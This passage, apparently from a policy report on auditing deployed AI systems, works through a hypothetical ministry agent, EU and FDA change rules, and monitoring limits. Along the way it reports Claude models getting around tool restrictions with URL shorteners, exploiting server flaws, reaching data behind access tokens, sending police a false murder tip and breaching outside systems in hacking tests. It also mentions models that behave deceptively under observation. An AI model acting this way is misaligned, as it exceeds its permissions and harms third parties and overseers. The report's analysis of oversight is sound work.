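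A cheating provider might also try to recognise the audit, as Volkswagen's software did, and give the auditor the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends test questions that look like ordinary traffic. When Mei and colleagues compared the rank-based test with their own method, it detected none of the 10% substitution, though they had adapted it.

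An auditor needs the claimed model's weights to use API-TAIL, so the ministry could use it on a cloud company that serves an open-weight model, but not on a supplier that keeps its weights secret. With such a supplier, the ministry could ask the system the same few hundred questions every month and compare the answers. This might reveal that something had changed, but not what.

### When a change makes a new system in law

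The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change can make that assessment out of date. The Act calls such a change a "substantial modification". The definition, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose.

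The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment. According to the wording in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, this applies even if the same customer keeps using it. Changes from learning after release are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the original assessment. CodeBot's gradual loss of its refusals would be unlikely to qualify, because nobody planned it.

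The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. The regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law.

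Older systems don't need a new certificate until their design changes significantly. For example, a supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a recruitment system before December 2027 can go on selling the same type and model under this exemption. The exemption spares suppliers from reassessing products that haven't changed, but it also gives them a reason to delay a major redesign, even one that would make the system safer, or to describe it as minor.

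The supplier will usually be the first to judge whether a change is substantial. If GPT-4o had been a high-risk system, OpenAI's tests of the update would have given the company little reason to think anything important had changed.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. A company that modifies one can become its legal provider, with a provider's duties. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's guide, a modification creates a new model if it uses at least a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less than that, so a holder could make a model much more dangerous and stay well below the threshold.

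### Approving changes in advance

American law lets the Food and Drug Administration approve a range of future changes to a medical device together with the device itself, if the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency's current guidance, recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

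The December 2024 version of the guidance describes a hypothetical AI program that monitors the heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen levels of patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the program on more data to reduce false alarms, but the retrained version must still detect nearly as many real emergencies as the original. The guidance does not specify these figures, but if the original detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of at most 2 percentage points, the retrained version must detect at least 88%.

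The manufacturer retrains the program as planned. False alarms fall from ten a day to six, and the tests show with the required confidence that the program still detects more than 88% of emergencies. Because this change is within the plan, the agency doesn't have to review the program again. The manufacturer updates the label, informs the hospitals and records the change.

After another round of retraining, the program's detection and false alarm rates stay the same, but the manufacturer notices that the program can now predict an emergency before it begins, and would like to advertise this. The manufacturer needs to submit a new application because the change is outside the plan, which contained no method for testing predictions. Doctors might also act differently on a warning about a future emergency than on an alarm about a present one.

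The manufacturer has to compare each retrained version with the original device, not with the previous version. If each update could be 2 points worse than the last, five updates could each pass the test and together lower detection from 90% to 80%. When each update is compared with the original, none can pass with detection below 88%. The same rule would have revealed CodeBot's decline, which was not visible from week to week.

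A manufacturer that departs from its plan generally can't legally sell the changed device. The guidance isn't binding, and a plan's value depends on its tests. A plan for GPT-4o without a test for sycophancy would have allowed the April update.

The ministry could put a similar plan in its contract. The plan might let the supplier install new weights if the agent leaks no more of the ministry's test documents than the original version did, but require a new inspection before the supplier adds a tool for sending email. It would cover changes the supplier makes to the agent, but not a change in the letters that arrive or an official's decision to start using the agent to draft replies to asylum seekers.

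## What appears only in use, and who can see it?

The ministry's officials could start using their agent to draft replies to asylum seekers without changing its weights, prompt or tools. Every digital fingerprint from the inspection would then still match. Inspecting the agent again would not reveal this new purpose, but someone could discover it by reading the drafts or asking the officials.

### Purpose, tools, reliance and scale

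A user's purpose often can't be seen in the product, because the same function can serve good and bad ends. Software that transcribes and translates phone calls works equally well for a medical helpline and for a unit that records a whole population's calls. In August 2025, journalists reported that an Israeli military unit was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, using the same kind of storage that any business can rent for its backups. Arms inspectors have the same difficulty with trucks. A supplier can try to list likely misuses before a sale, but Ziosi and colleagues write that most organisations don't do so systematically.

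An agent's tools can also have effects that nobody foresaw when testing them one at a time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models using URL-shortening services to get around limits in their web-page fetching tool. A shortener gives a page a short address that redirects to the original. The shortener and the fetching tool may each work as intended, and an agent can still combine them to get around a restriction. In other cases, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or reached data that its owner had put behind an access token or a fee. Anthropic was running these models itself, in evaluations and internal work, but they acted on real websites. A simulated website would have had the same weaknesses only if a tester had thought to add them.

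How much people rely on an AI system's answers also appears only in use. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. A tester could have measured how often ChatGPT invented cases, but not how often a lawyer would file one without looking it up.

How much people rely on a model can change the amount of harm it causes, even when its error rate stays the same. Suppose the ministry's agent makes a serious mistake in one letter out of 200. In the first month, officials catch 90% of these mistakes, so one letter in 2,000 goes out with a serious mistake. By the sixth month, they trust the agent more and catch only 40%, so about one in 330 does. Serious mistakes now reach recipients six times as often, but retesting the agent would show no change.

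Some effects are too small to see in any one conversation. Suppose the agent marks 20% of letters in the country's main language as urgent, but only 18% of equally urgent letters in a minority language. No clerk could notice this from the letters on her desk. The ministry would need about 6,000 letters in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual standard of statistical significance. In a real case, the flattery in OpenAI's update to GPT-4o became clear only at scale. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who doubt that incident reports can capture harm spread over thousands of people, since each person affected may see no sign of it.

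### What practitioners find hard to monitor

NIST AI 800-4, a study by Rao and colleagues published in March 2026, sorts the monitoring of AI systems into six categories. The middle column of the table applies each category to the ministry.

| Category | What the ministry would ask | A difficulty that practitioners or researchers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the agent still summarise tenders correctly? | Few sets of real cases with known right answers |
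| Operational | Is the service running, and fast enough? | Logs scattered over many systems |
| Human factors | Do officials understand and check its answers? | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
| Security | Is anyone attacking or misusing it? | Models that behave deceptively while under observation |
| Compliance | Does the ministry's use follow the law and the contract? | Little tracking of breaches of the terms of service |
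| Large-scale impacts | Do mistakes fall more heavily on some groups? | No settled measures of benefit to people |

The evidence comes from three online workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One workshop had 33 people from federal agencies, another had 26 invited outside experts, and the largest had 157 attendees. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by category and by the kind of problem they described. This method is good for learning what troubles people who do the work, but not for measuring how common or serious each problem is. The review also included no papers from after June 2025, and agents have changed a lot since then.

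Workshop participants focused more on human factors, and less on security, than the published papers did. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected human factors. A ministry that based its monitoring plan on the papers might watch carefully for hackers but fail to notice that clerks had stopped checking the agent's letters.

Other gaps affected every category. Participants had no trusted standards for what to measure or how, and some didn't know what they were supposed to do when they found an anomaly. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Public databases of AI incidents use different criteria, so nobody can simply add up their entries. A supplier also has little reason to build monitoring that customers won't pay for, and even less to publish incidents that embarrass it.

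### Who can see the system, correct it and stop it

Much of the answer depends on who runs the machines. A model can be supplied as a hosted service, as files on the customer's own servers, as open weights, or through a private cloud, where the customer runs it in a closed-off area of a cloud company's data centre.

| Form of delivery | Who can see the inputs | Who can correct the system | Who can stop it |
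|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the supplier | The customer, and the supplier unless it has promised not to look | The supplier, for all customers at once | The supplier |
| Private cloud | The customer; the cloud company usually sees only billing and usage records | The customer, with new versions from the supplier | The customer, or the cloud company by closing the account |
| Customer's own servers | The customer | The customer, with new versions from the supplier | The customer |
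| Open weights | Whoever runs each copy | Whoever runs each copy | Nobody can stop every copy |

A contract can change these usual arrangements. For example, a ministry with its own servers could agree to send the supplier its logs each month. Without such an agreement, the supplier learns very little. Microsoft (2025) acknowledges that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers or devices. The problem is worse when one company builds an application on another company's model. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that the model's developer doesn't know how people use it unless the company that built the application monitors that use and passes the information on.

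A supplier that hosts the system can correct a fault for everyone in a day. If the ministry has the files, the supplier can only send a new version and rely on a technician to install it. Hosting also lets the supplier stop the system. Anthropic could withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 only because the model was hosted.

Checks before release therefore matter most when nobody can recall the release. Suppose the tests miss a flaw that does the same amount of harm on every day of use. If a hosting supplier notices the flaw after 30 days and fixes it a day later, the flaw does 31 days' worth of harm. If the developer published the weights and people keep using flawed copies for three years, it does about 1,095 days' worth, or 35 times as much. If the hosting supplier could accept tests that miss 10% of such flaws, the open developer would need tests that miss only about 0.3% for the expected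 harm to be equal.

The ratio is too high for ordinary bugs, because honest users install corrected versions and outside researchers who can study the weights may find some flaws sooner. It is too low for flaws that help people do harm, because anyone who values such a flaw will keep the old copy, perhaps for longer than three years. The developer also can't watch people use the model, so the developer may take much longer than 30 days to learn of a problem.

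A developer can rely less on the first check if it hosts a model and monitors it for several months before publishing the weights. It would then find the common faults while it could still fix them. It would not learn what people do with the model after retraining it to remove its safeguards, because nobody can retrain a hosted model that way without the developer's help.

A sale to a single ministry that runs the agent on its own servers is a less extreme case. The supplier can't switch the agent off, but it knows who has the files and can contact the ministry, withhold updates or go to court.

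### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

A company can run the servers a customer uses and still know little about what the customer does on them. In May 2025, Microsoft announced that a review of its work for the Israel Ministry of Defense had found no evidence that anyone had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken the terms of service. Staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft pointed out that the review didn't cover software on the ministry's own servers or a government cloud that other companies supported.

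On 6 August, The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Human Rights Watch (2025) identifies the unit as Unit 8200, part of military intelligence. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this use. Nine days after the report, the company announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling.

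In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, told employees on 25 September that the reviewers had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including evidence of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. The reviewers had not opened any of the ministry's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. They worked from Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

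Storage use alone is weak evidence of purpose, since maps and backups take up space too. It was stronger evidence for reviewers who could compare it with a precise allegation, which the reviewers in May did not have. Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not access. Microsoft learned about its customer from the press and acted 50 days later.

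Microsoft has not said that it confirmed mass surveillance, and it could hardly have done so without reading or hearing what the unit had stored. Disabling the services may not have ended any such surveillance, since Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* mentions public reports that the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud. A supplier that stops serving a customer also loses any view it had of the customer's conduct.

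The company has since been strengthening its checks before it signs national-security contracts, and it now lets employees anonymously report concerns about how its technology is used. The new checks may lead it to turn away some customers whose plans are already suspicious. Employees' reports could be more useful for detecting a purpose that develops later, because an engineer who helps a customer every week may notice something that the accounts department never hears about.

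### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to restrict what a customer used Claude for in a setting where, by its own account, it could not observe that use. Scientific American reports that in late 2024 the company made Claude available on a platform that was run by the defence software company Palantir and could handle information classified up to "secret". By public accounts, Claude was the first large language model to operate inside classified systems. The Pentagon later demanded that AI be available for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

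In March 2026, after months of failed negotiation, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations.

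In April, Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no visibility into its technology once the Pentagon had deployed it, and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). It added that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them. Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* reports that Anthropic also said in the filing that it could not manipulate Claude inside classified military networks. Anthropic had an obvious reason to say this, since the government's case rested partly on fear of interference. But the claim is plausible, because classified networks are designed to keep outsiders out.

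The courts have disagreed. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including a review by the full court.

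Anthropic's denial and the court's worry can both be right. A supplier may have no way to access a model after delivery, and the model may still refuse an order in the middle of an operation because of a tendency it acquired in training. The buyer can test for such refusals before relying on the model, but the tests could easily miss a rare one.

A trained refusal works without monitoring, but the model can respond only to what it receives. If an analyst asks it to translate one phone call, the request looks the same whether a judge approved the wiretap or the analyst's unit records everyone. A contract can explicitly forbid mass surveillance, but someone has to check whether the customer complies. Journalists uncovered what Microsoft's customer was doing. Their work would be harder inside a classified network, where a source might go to prison for talking to them. The Pentagon's lawyers,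 its inspector general and members of Congress are better placed to look, so the supplier has to rely on the government to police itself.

### Mistakes that monitors miss

Even a monitor who can read every record still has to recognise mistakes. In a test, she can usually compare the system's output with the right answer, but Rao and colleagues report that right answers are often late, expensive or impossible to get once the system is in use. For example, nobody at the ministry knows what a perfect summary of this morning's tender would contain.

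The ministry might use a second model to check the summaries. Let *r* be the true share of bad summaries, *d* the chance that the checker flags a bad one, and *a* the chance that it wrongly flags a good one. The share of summaries it flags is then

*f* = *rd* + (1 − *r*)*a*

which gives

*r* = (*f* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*)

Suppose the checker flags 5.85% of summaries. If it catches 90% of bad summaries and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, then 1% of the summaries are bad. If it wrongly flags 5.8% of good ones instead, only about one summary in 1,700 is bad. A difference of 0.8 percentage points in the rate of wrong flags therefore makes the agent look 17 times better. To measure that rate to within 0.4 points, clerks would have to compare more than 11,000 good summaries with the original tenders. They would do better to reread about 2,400 randomly chosen summaries without the checker, which would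 give them the agent's error rate to the same precision, but few ministries receive that many tenders in a year.

The records may also be in several places. If a confidential tender leaks, the supplier's log may show that somebody asked the agent to send a file, while the ministry's email server shows only that an account called "agent" sent one. An investigator trying to find out which official gave the order must match the two records by time, which fails if the clocks differ or if the agent was serving 30 people at once. The usual remedy is to attach the same session number to every step in every log. Someone has to set this up before the leak, and if the supplier, the cloud company and the makers of the tools are different firms, they all have to agree to it. Staff who consult an AI service from their personal accounts leave nothing in the ministry's logs.

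### A false tip and 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's experience suggests how long detection can take under good conditions. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated task in which it invented and performed example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the text, in which the model claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the site contained no description of the killer.

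Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. An inspector who read those instructions beforehand might well have thought they were strict.

The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, already marked as spam, so no detective had spent time on it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident, though by the dates it was closer to twelve weeks.

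Anthropic was running the model itself on its own task, so customer privacy did not prevent it from reading the record. The submission was probably hard to catch because it looked harmless. Websites routinely receive forms, and a monitor designed to detect break-ins would probably not have flagged this one. Anthropic says the cases it has found of this and the other unintended actions had minimal real-world impact. It has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such actions.

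Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a more serious set of cases, which took even longer to find. On four occasions, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on 30 July. The search missed a batch of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering records to share with METR, the outside evaluator. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, which staff might not have found until much later if they hadn't been preparing the records for METR.

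The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is fairly reassuring about this type of incident, although Claude was judging other Claude models and may share some of their blind spots. People could not have done the review, because at five minutes per transcript it would take one person more than 400 working years. If Claude had wrongly flagged one transcript in 1,000, staff would have had to sort 9,200 false alarms from the four real incidents.

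The ministry would have far fewer records to search, but probably no research team to search them. It would also be looking for problems that nobody had described to it yet.

### Privacy and reports that contain only totals

Better monitoring means reading more of what people write. The members of the public who write to the ministry did not choose its AI supplier, and some of them describe illnesses, debts or violent husbands. Officials may stop asking the agent frank questions if a manager can read them. The logs are also worth stealing, because they gather in one place records that used to be kept separately. Rao and colleagues note that the law may forbid companies to share activity logs containing personal data without consent. Removing names doesn't always make the logs anonymous, since the times and details of an agent's actions can identify the person using it.

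Some monitoring tools therefore report only totals. Clio, a tool from Anthropic, uses a model to summarise conversations and group similar ones together, so that analysts can read descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations. The ministry could learn, without opening a letter, that 4% of its agent's work now concerned asylum cases, although nobody had planned for any. Totals are also the natural way to look for effects that no single letter could show, such as the difference between the two languages.

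Usage totals are much less useful for rare events and small groups of users. If a tool reports only groups of at least 100 users, an intelligence unit with 50 analysts will never appear. The false murder tip was one form among many, and would have been hidden in a total for "filling in web forms". Rao and colleagues quote Clio's developers on this trade-off between privacy and detail. The developers also caution that the tool can't establish for certain what a user intended. Totals aren't perfectly private either. If the count of asylum letters rises from zero to 40 in the week that one official joins an office, her colleagues will know the letters are hers.

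The privacy objection is strongest against a supplier, or a foreign government, that reads everything in case it finds a problem. It is weaker when the ministry's own auditor opens a particular session for a stated reason. A sensible arrangement would use totals for routine monitoring and run automatic checks for serious misconduct on the ministry's own machines, so that the text stays there. If a check flagged a session, an auditor could read it with a second person's approval and log the access.

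This would protect the public's letters reasonably well and might have caught the murder tip, if someone had included unexpected form submissions among the checks. It would not help against a ministry whose leaders had decided to misuse the agent, because they would also control the auditor. A supplier worried about that could insist on receiving some totals directly, such as hours of audio transcribed each week. If the ministry had bought the agent to summarise tenders, it would then have to explain why it was transcribing 10,000 hours of phone calls.

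## What should an AI audit certify, and for how long?

A supplier can object to 10,000 hours of transcribed phone calls only if somebody wrote down beforehand what the ministry was allowed to use its agent for. An audit also needs a stated claim to check, because it is an independent judgement, based on evidence, of whether that claim is true. The claim might be that the delivered files are the ones the supplier tested, or that the agent puts fewer than 5% of letters in the wrong pile. The judgement is independent if the auditor gains no more from one answer than from the other.

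An inspection at handover cannot support the claim "this model is safe." The claim sets no limit that a test result could break, so a supplier can explain away any failure as an unusual case. Its truth also depends on documents, users and tools that the auditor hasn't seen. One agent leaked twenty times as often when it was moved to an office that handled submissions from the internet.

Certifying an AI system as "unbiased" rather than "safe" is narrower but may still be too vague. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) discusses COMPAS, a tool used in American courts to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, but its developer, Northpointe, disagreed. ProPublica had measured how often people who did not reoffend were flagged as likely to, while Northpointe had measured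 how often the people flagged did not reoffend. Researchers later ran an auditing program on the same data and confirmed both findings.

Suppose a tool predicts which defendants will reoffend in two groups of 1,000. In the first group, 500 people reoffend, and the tool flags 500 people, 350 of them correctly. In the second, 250 people reoffend, and the tool flags 250, 175 of them correctly. A flag is therefore right 70% of the time in both groups. But the tool wrongly flags 30% of the people in the first group who do not reoffend (150 of 500), and only 10% in the second (75 of 750). An auditor who certified this tool as "fair" would be choosing the first measure of fairness over the second without disclosing that choice.

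Developers' own safety promises are often hard to audit because they are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, so an auditor can't establish whether a company has broken those promises. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores measure what the policies promise, and a company may do better or worse in practice.

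### Which properties can an auditor establish?

The table sorts eleven properties of the ministry's purchase by when an auditor can know about them.

| Property | When an auditor can know it | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the files | Verifiable before handover | A matching digital fingerprint |
| Tools and permissions on delivery | Verifiable before handover | The configuration, and a failed attempt at each forbidden action |
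| Identity of the buyer | Verifiable before handover | Official registers and a confirmed signature |
| A dangerous capability | Verifiable before handover if present; its absence is only estimable | One documented success, or repeated failures by a strong team |
| Refusal rate on known requests | Estimable before handover | Repeated runs of a fixed list, with the safeguards on |
| Rate of common mistakes | Estimable before handover | A random sample of real documents that people have also worked through |
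| Rare failures | Estimable before handover, as an upper limit | A very large number of clean trials, then records of use |
| Hidden behaviour | Estimable before handover, but only weakly | A working trigger, or a difference between matched tests and real use |
| The buyer's actual purpose | Observable only in use | Logs, interviews with staff or a whistleblower |
| Reliance by staff | Observable only in use | Deliberate errors slipped into the work, to see how many staff catch |
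| Harm to particular groups | Observable only in use | Outcomes for comparable people over thousands of cases |

Some of what an auditor must check depends on the case. A ministry is easy to identify, but a private company may have hidden owners. If the supplier hosts the model, the auditor needs attestation as well as a fingerprint.

Before handover, an auditor can check whether the ministry will keep logs, who may read them, and whether anybody has the authority to switch the agent off. She can't yet observe what the agent is used for, how much people rely on it, or whether it harms particular groups, but these checks are still useful for those questions.

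### An audit statement for the ministry

Suppose the ministry decides to run the agent on its own servers and pays an auditor to test it first. The ministry sets three limits. The agent may leak at most one in 10,000 ordinary documents, leak at most 5% of documents in which an attacker has planted hidden instructions, and missort at most 5% of letters. A sound statement from the auditor might look like this, with invented results:

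| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Version | The model files whose SHA-256 fingerprint is in the annex, as delivered on 15 January 2027 |
| Configuration | System prompt 4 and filter set 2, also fingerprinted; tools for reading letters and tenders, editing a test copy of the payment software and searching the web; no email; memory off |
| Conditions | Documents drawn at random from the ministry's 2026 archive, in both official languages, with safeguards on and no official checking the output |
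| Leaks, ordinary documents | None in 30,000; the true rate is probably below 1 in 10,000 |
| Leaks, planted instructions | 8 in 400 separately written attacks, or 2% (95% interval: 0.9% to 3.9%) |
| Wrongly sorted letters | 30 in 1,000, or 3% (95% interval: 2.0% to 4.3%) |
| Tender summaries | Serious omissions in 2 of 40, or 5% (95% interval: 0.6% to 16.9%); too few to certify |
| Conclusion | The agent meets the ministry's three limits under these conditions |
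| Uses excluded | Replying to the public, changing the live payment software, and relying on a summary without reading the tender |
| Events that require a new check | Any change to a fingerprint outside the approved plan; a new tool or kind of work; a confirmed leak; planted instructions in more than 1 document in 400 |
| Expiry | 15 May 2027 |
| Independence | The ministry paid the auditor; the supplier could correct facts in the draft but not change the findings |

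If the agent handles 2,000 documents a day, the result for ordinary documents means the ministry could be accepting as many as one leak every five days. The small sample of tenders is realistic, because each one takes a clerk a day or more to read. The auditor therefore excludes tenders, which she couldn't test properly, even though they are one of the main reasons the ministry wanted the agent.

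The list of events covers changes that somebody will notice. The statement also needs an expiry date to account for gradual changes, and an auditor can calculate that date instead of picking a round number. Suppose one document in 1,000 now contains planted instructions, attackers double that share every three months, and the ministry will tolerate one such leak per 10,000 documents. At the upper limit of 3.9%, the agent would leak one document in about 25,600 today. The rate would reach one in 10,000 after just over four months, so the statement lasts for four months. The doubling rate is a guess and the weakest assumption, so the auditor should replace it with the ministry's own counts when she renews the statement.

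A vaguer certificate might read, "This AI agent has passed independent safety testing and is approved for government use." It has no version number, so the ministry could go on displaying it after replacing the model. "Government use" would cover the asylum letters, which nobody tested. It also has no date, so it never expires. The certificate could itself cause harm, since officials who believe the agent is certified safe have less reason to check its work.

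An audit should not certify that a model is free of hidden behaviour, because some backdoors are undetectable in practice and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. *The Evaluation Differential* addresses the second problem.

The sound statement contains the yes or no that a minister might reasonably demand, because it certifies that the agent meets three limits. The auditor is responsible for that claim and cannot avoid responsibility by reporting a page of intervals. The ministry chose the limits, so it is responsible for whether they are strict enough.

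### Auditing as a running estimate

Vadlamani and colleagues propose that auditing should continue after deployment, and they treat it as a statistical problem. The auditor states a constraint on the system, such as "no more than 5% of letters in the wrong pile". She then estimates the risk that the system is violating it, updates the estimate as new data arrive, and calls for action if the risk becomes too high.

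Ordinary statistical tests are a poor fit because they are designed for a single look at the data. With weekly testing, false alarms would accumulate, as they do in audits for substituted models. The tools that Vadlamani and colleagues point to include sequential methods, which remain valid however often the auditor looks.

One simple method of this kind works like a bet against the constraint. The auditor starts with a score of 1. Each week, clerks sort 40 randomly chosen letters themselves and compare the results with the agent's. Every letter the agent put in the wrong pile doubles the score, and every correct one multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. If the true error rate is exactly 5%, the score stays level on average:

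0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × (0.90/0.95) = 1

If the error rate is lower, the score tends to fall. Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of the score *ever* reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20 as long as the agent satisfies the constraint. The auditor can therefore check the score after every letter and raise an alarm at 20, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5%.

If the error rate is already 10% when she starts, the score grows by about 2.1% per letter in the long run and reaches 20 after roughly 145 letters, or just under four weeks. If the error rate is instead 3% for the first ten weeks, the score falls so low that a later rise to 10% takes about 19 weeks to detect. Restarting the score at 1 each time the audit statement is renewed limits this delay, but each restart adds a new 5% risk of a false alarm.

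This takes perhaps two hours of the ministry clerks' time a week. It works because a clerk can tell which pile a letter belongs in. Vadlamani and colleagues acknowledge that safety usually lacks such a specification, and that much research assumes people recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it. Fairness has some fixed rules to test against, such as the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines. The paper is a position statement, so it suggests a way to frame the problem but does not include a trial of a complete audit.

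It counts an audit as a success if the developer uses the findings to produce a version that passes. That is sensible only if the next audit uses new letters, because a supplier that saw which 40 letters the agent got wrong could train the agent on those 40 and change little else.

### Why a file full of incident reports is not an evaluation

The ministry will also collect other records, such as complaints, error messages and the reports that the law or its contract requires. Judging the agent from these would be cheaper than paying clerks to re-sort letters. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that such records often can't support that judgement, however accurate they are. Their main example is self-driving cars.

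California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their mileage and every "disengagement", when the automated system stopped driving and a person took over. Disengagements per mile are not a reliable way to rank the companies, because they chose different routes and test strategies. A careful company on difficult streets could look worse than a careless one on empty roads. The reports also left out some testing, including tests on private roads and outside the state. California's motor vehicle department presents the reports as records of each permit holder's activity, not as a comparison between companies.

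The federal government collects crash reports instead. These help identify dangerous incidents, but they can be incomplete or unverified, and several reports may describe one crash. They also don't include how far the cars drove. If one company's cars crash 40 times in 8 million miles and another's crash 10 times in 1 million miles, the first company reports more crashes but has a lower crash rate, 5 per million miles compared with 10.

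The missing number is what Lin and colleagues call exposure, the number of opportunities for something to go wrong. The ministry could make the same mistake with its own records. Suppose it receives six complaints about wrongly sorted letters in the first half of the year, when the agent handles 60,000 letters, and three in the second half, when it handles 20,000. The rate has risen from one complaint per 10,000 letters to one per 6,667, even though the drop in complaints makes the agent seem to have improved. The ministry can't calculate these rates afterwards if nobody counted the letters.

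Data on outcomes are as easy to lose as data on exposure. A person whose urgent letter went into the ordinary pile may never know, so the number of complaints depends on who complains as well as on how often the agent fails. Lin and colleagues conclude that, before a system goes into use, developers and regulators should decide what a later evaluation will need. They call the result an evaluation contract, which begins with the claim that somebody will want to test, then specifies the outcome to measure, the opportunities to count, the conditions covered, how to record events, and who may see the data.

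For the ministry, this means counting letters by language and type from the first day, recording which version of the agent sorted each one, and having people check a random sample, so that an auditor who arrives a year later can calculate a rate. Lin and colleagues have not tried such a contract, and they don't dismiss compliance records, which still help find faults. One confirmed leak is a good reason to investigate even if nobody knows the rate.

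An evaluation with better data can also be less independent. A study of Waymo's driverless cars compared 7.14 million miles without a human driver against benchmarks for human drivers. No outsider could have made this comparison from the public crash reports, because it required mileage records from Waymo, which had an obvious interest in the result. Lin and colleagues think excluding the operator would make many evaluations impossible. They recommend publishing the definitions and methods, and having outsiders repeat the analysis where possible.

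### How hard did the auditor look?

An auditor's findings depend on what the developer lets her see. With black-box access, she can only send inputs to the system and read the outputs. White-box access includes the weights and the training process, and grey-box access falls in between. Vadlamani and colleagues describe white-box access as typical for a company's own staff, grey-box access for trusted outside auditors, and black-box access for researchers and the public. Regulators may get white-box or grey-box access. The people with the least access still matter because they see how systems are actually used, as the reporters who investigated Microsoft's Israeli customer did.

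*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell a brief inspection from a thorough one. A level 1 audit usually takes a few weeks, covers one system, and provides "limited assurance". The auditors access several versions and settings of the system through the developer's API, and they also see a limited amount of unpublished information.

Level 2 provides "moderate assurance", takes at least several months, and covers the company's practices as well as its systems. The auditors get grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company divides its computing power, and unredacted safety cases (the developer's detailed arguments that a system is safe enough). They interview staff in several departments, do some continuous monitoring, and can test the system with all its safeguards removed.

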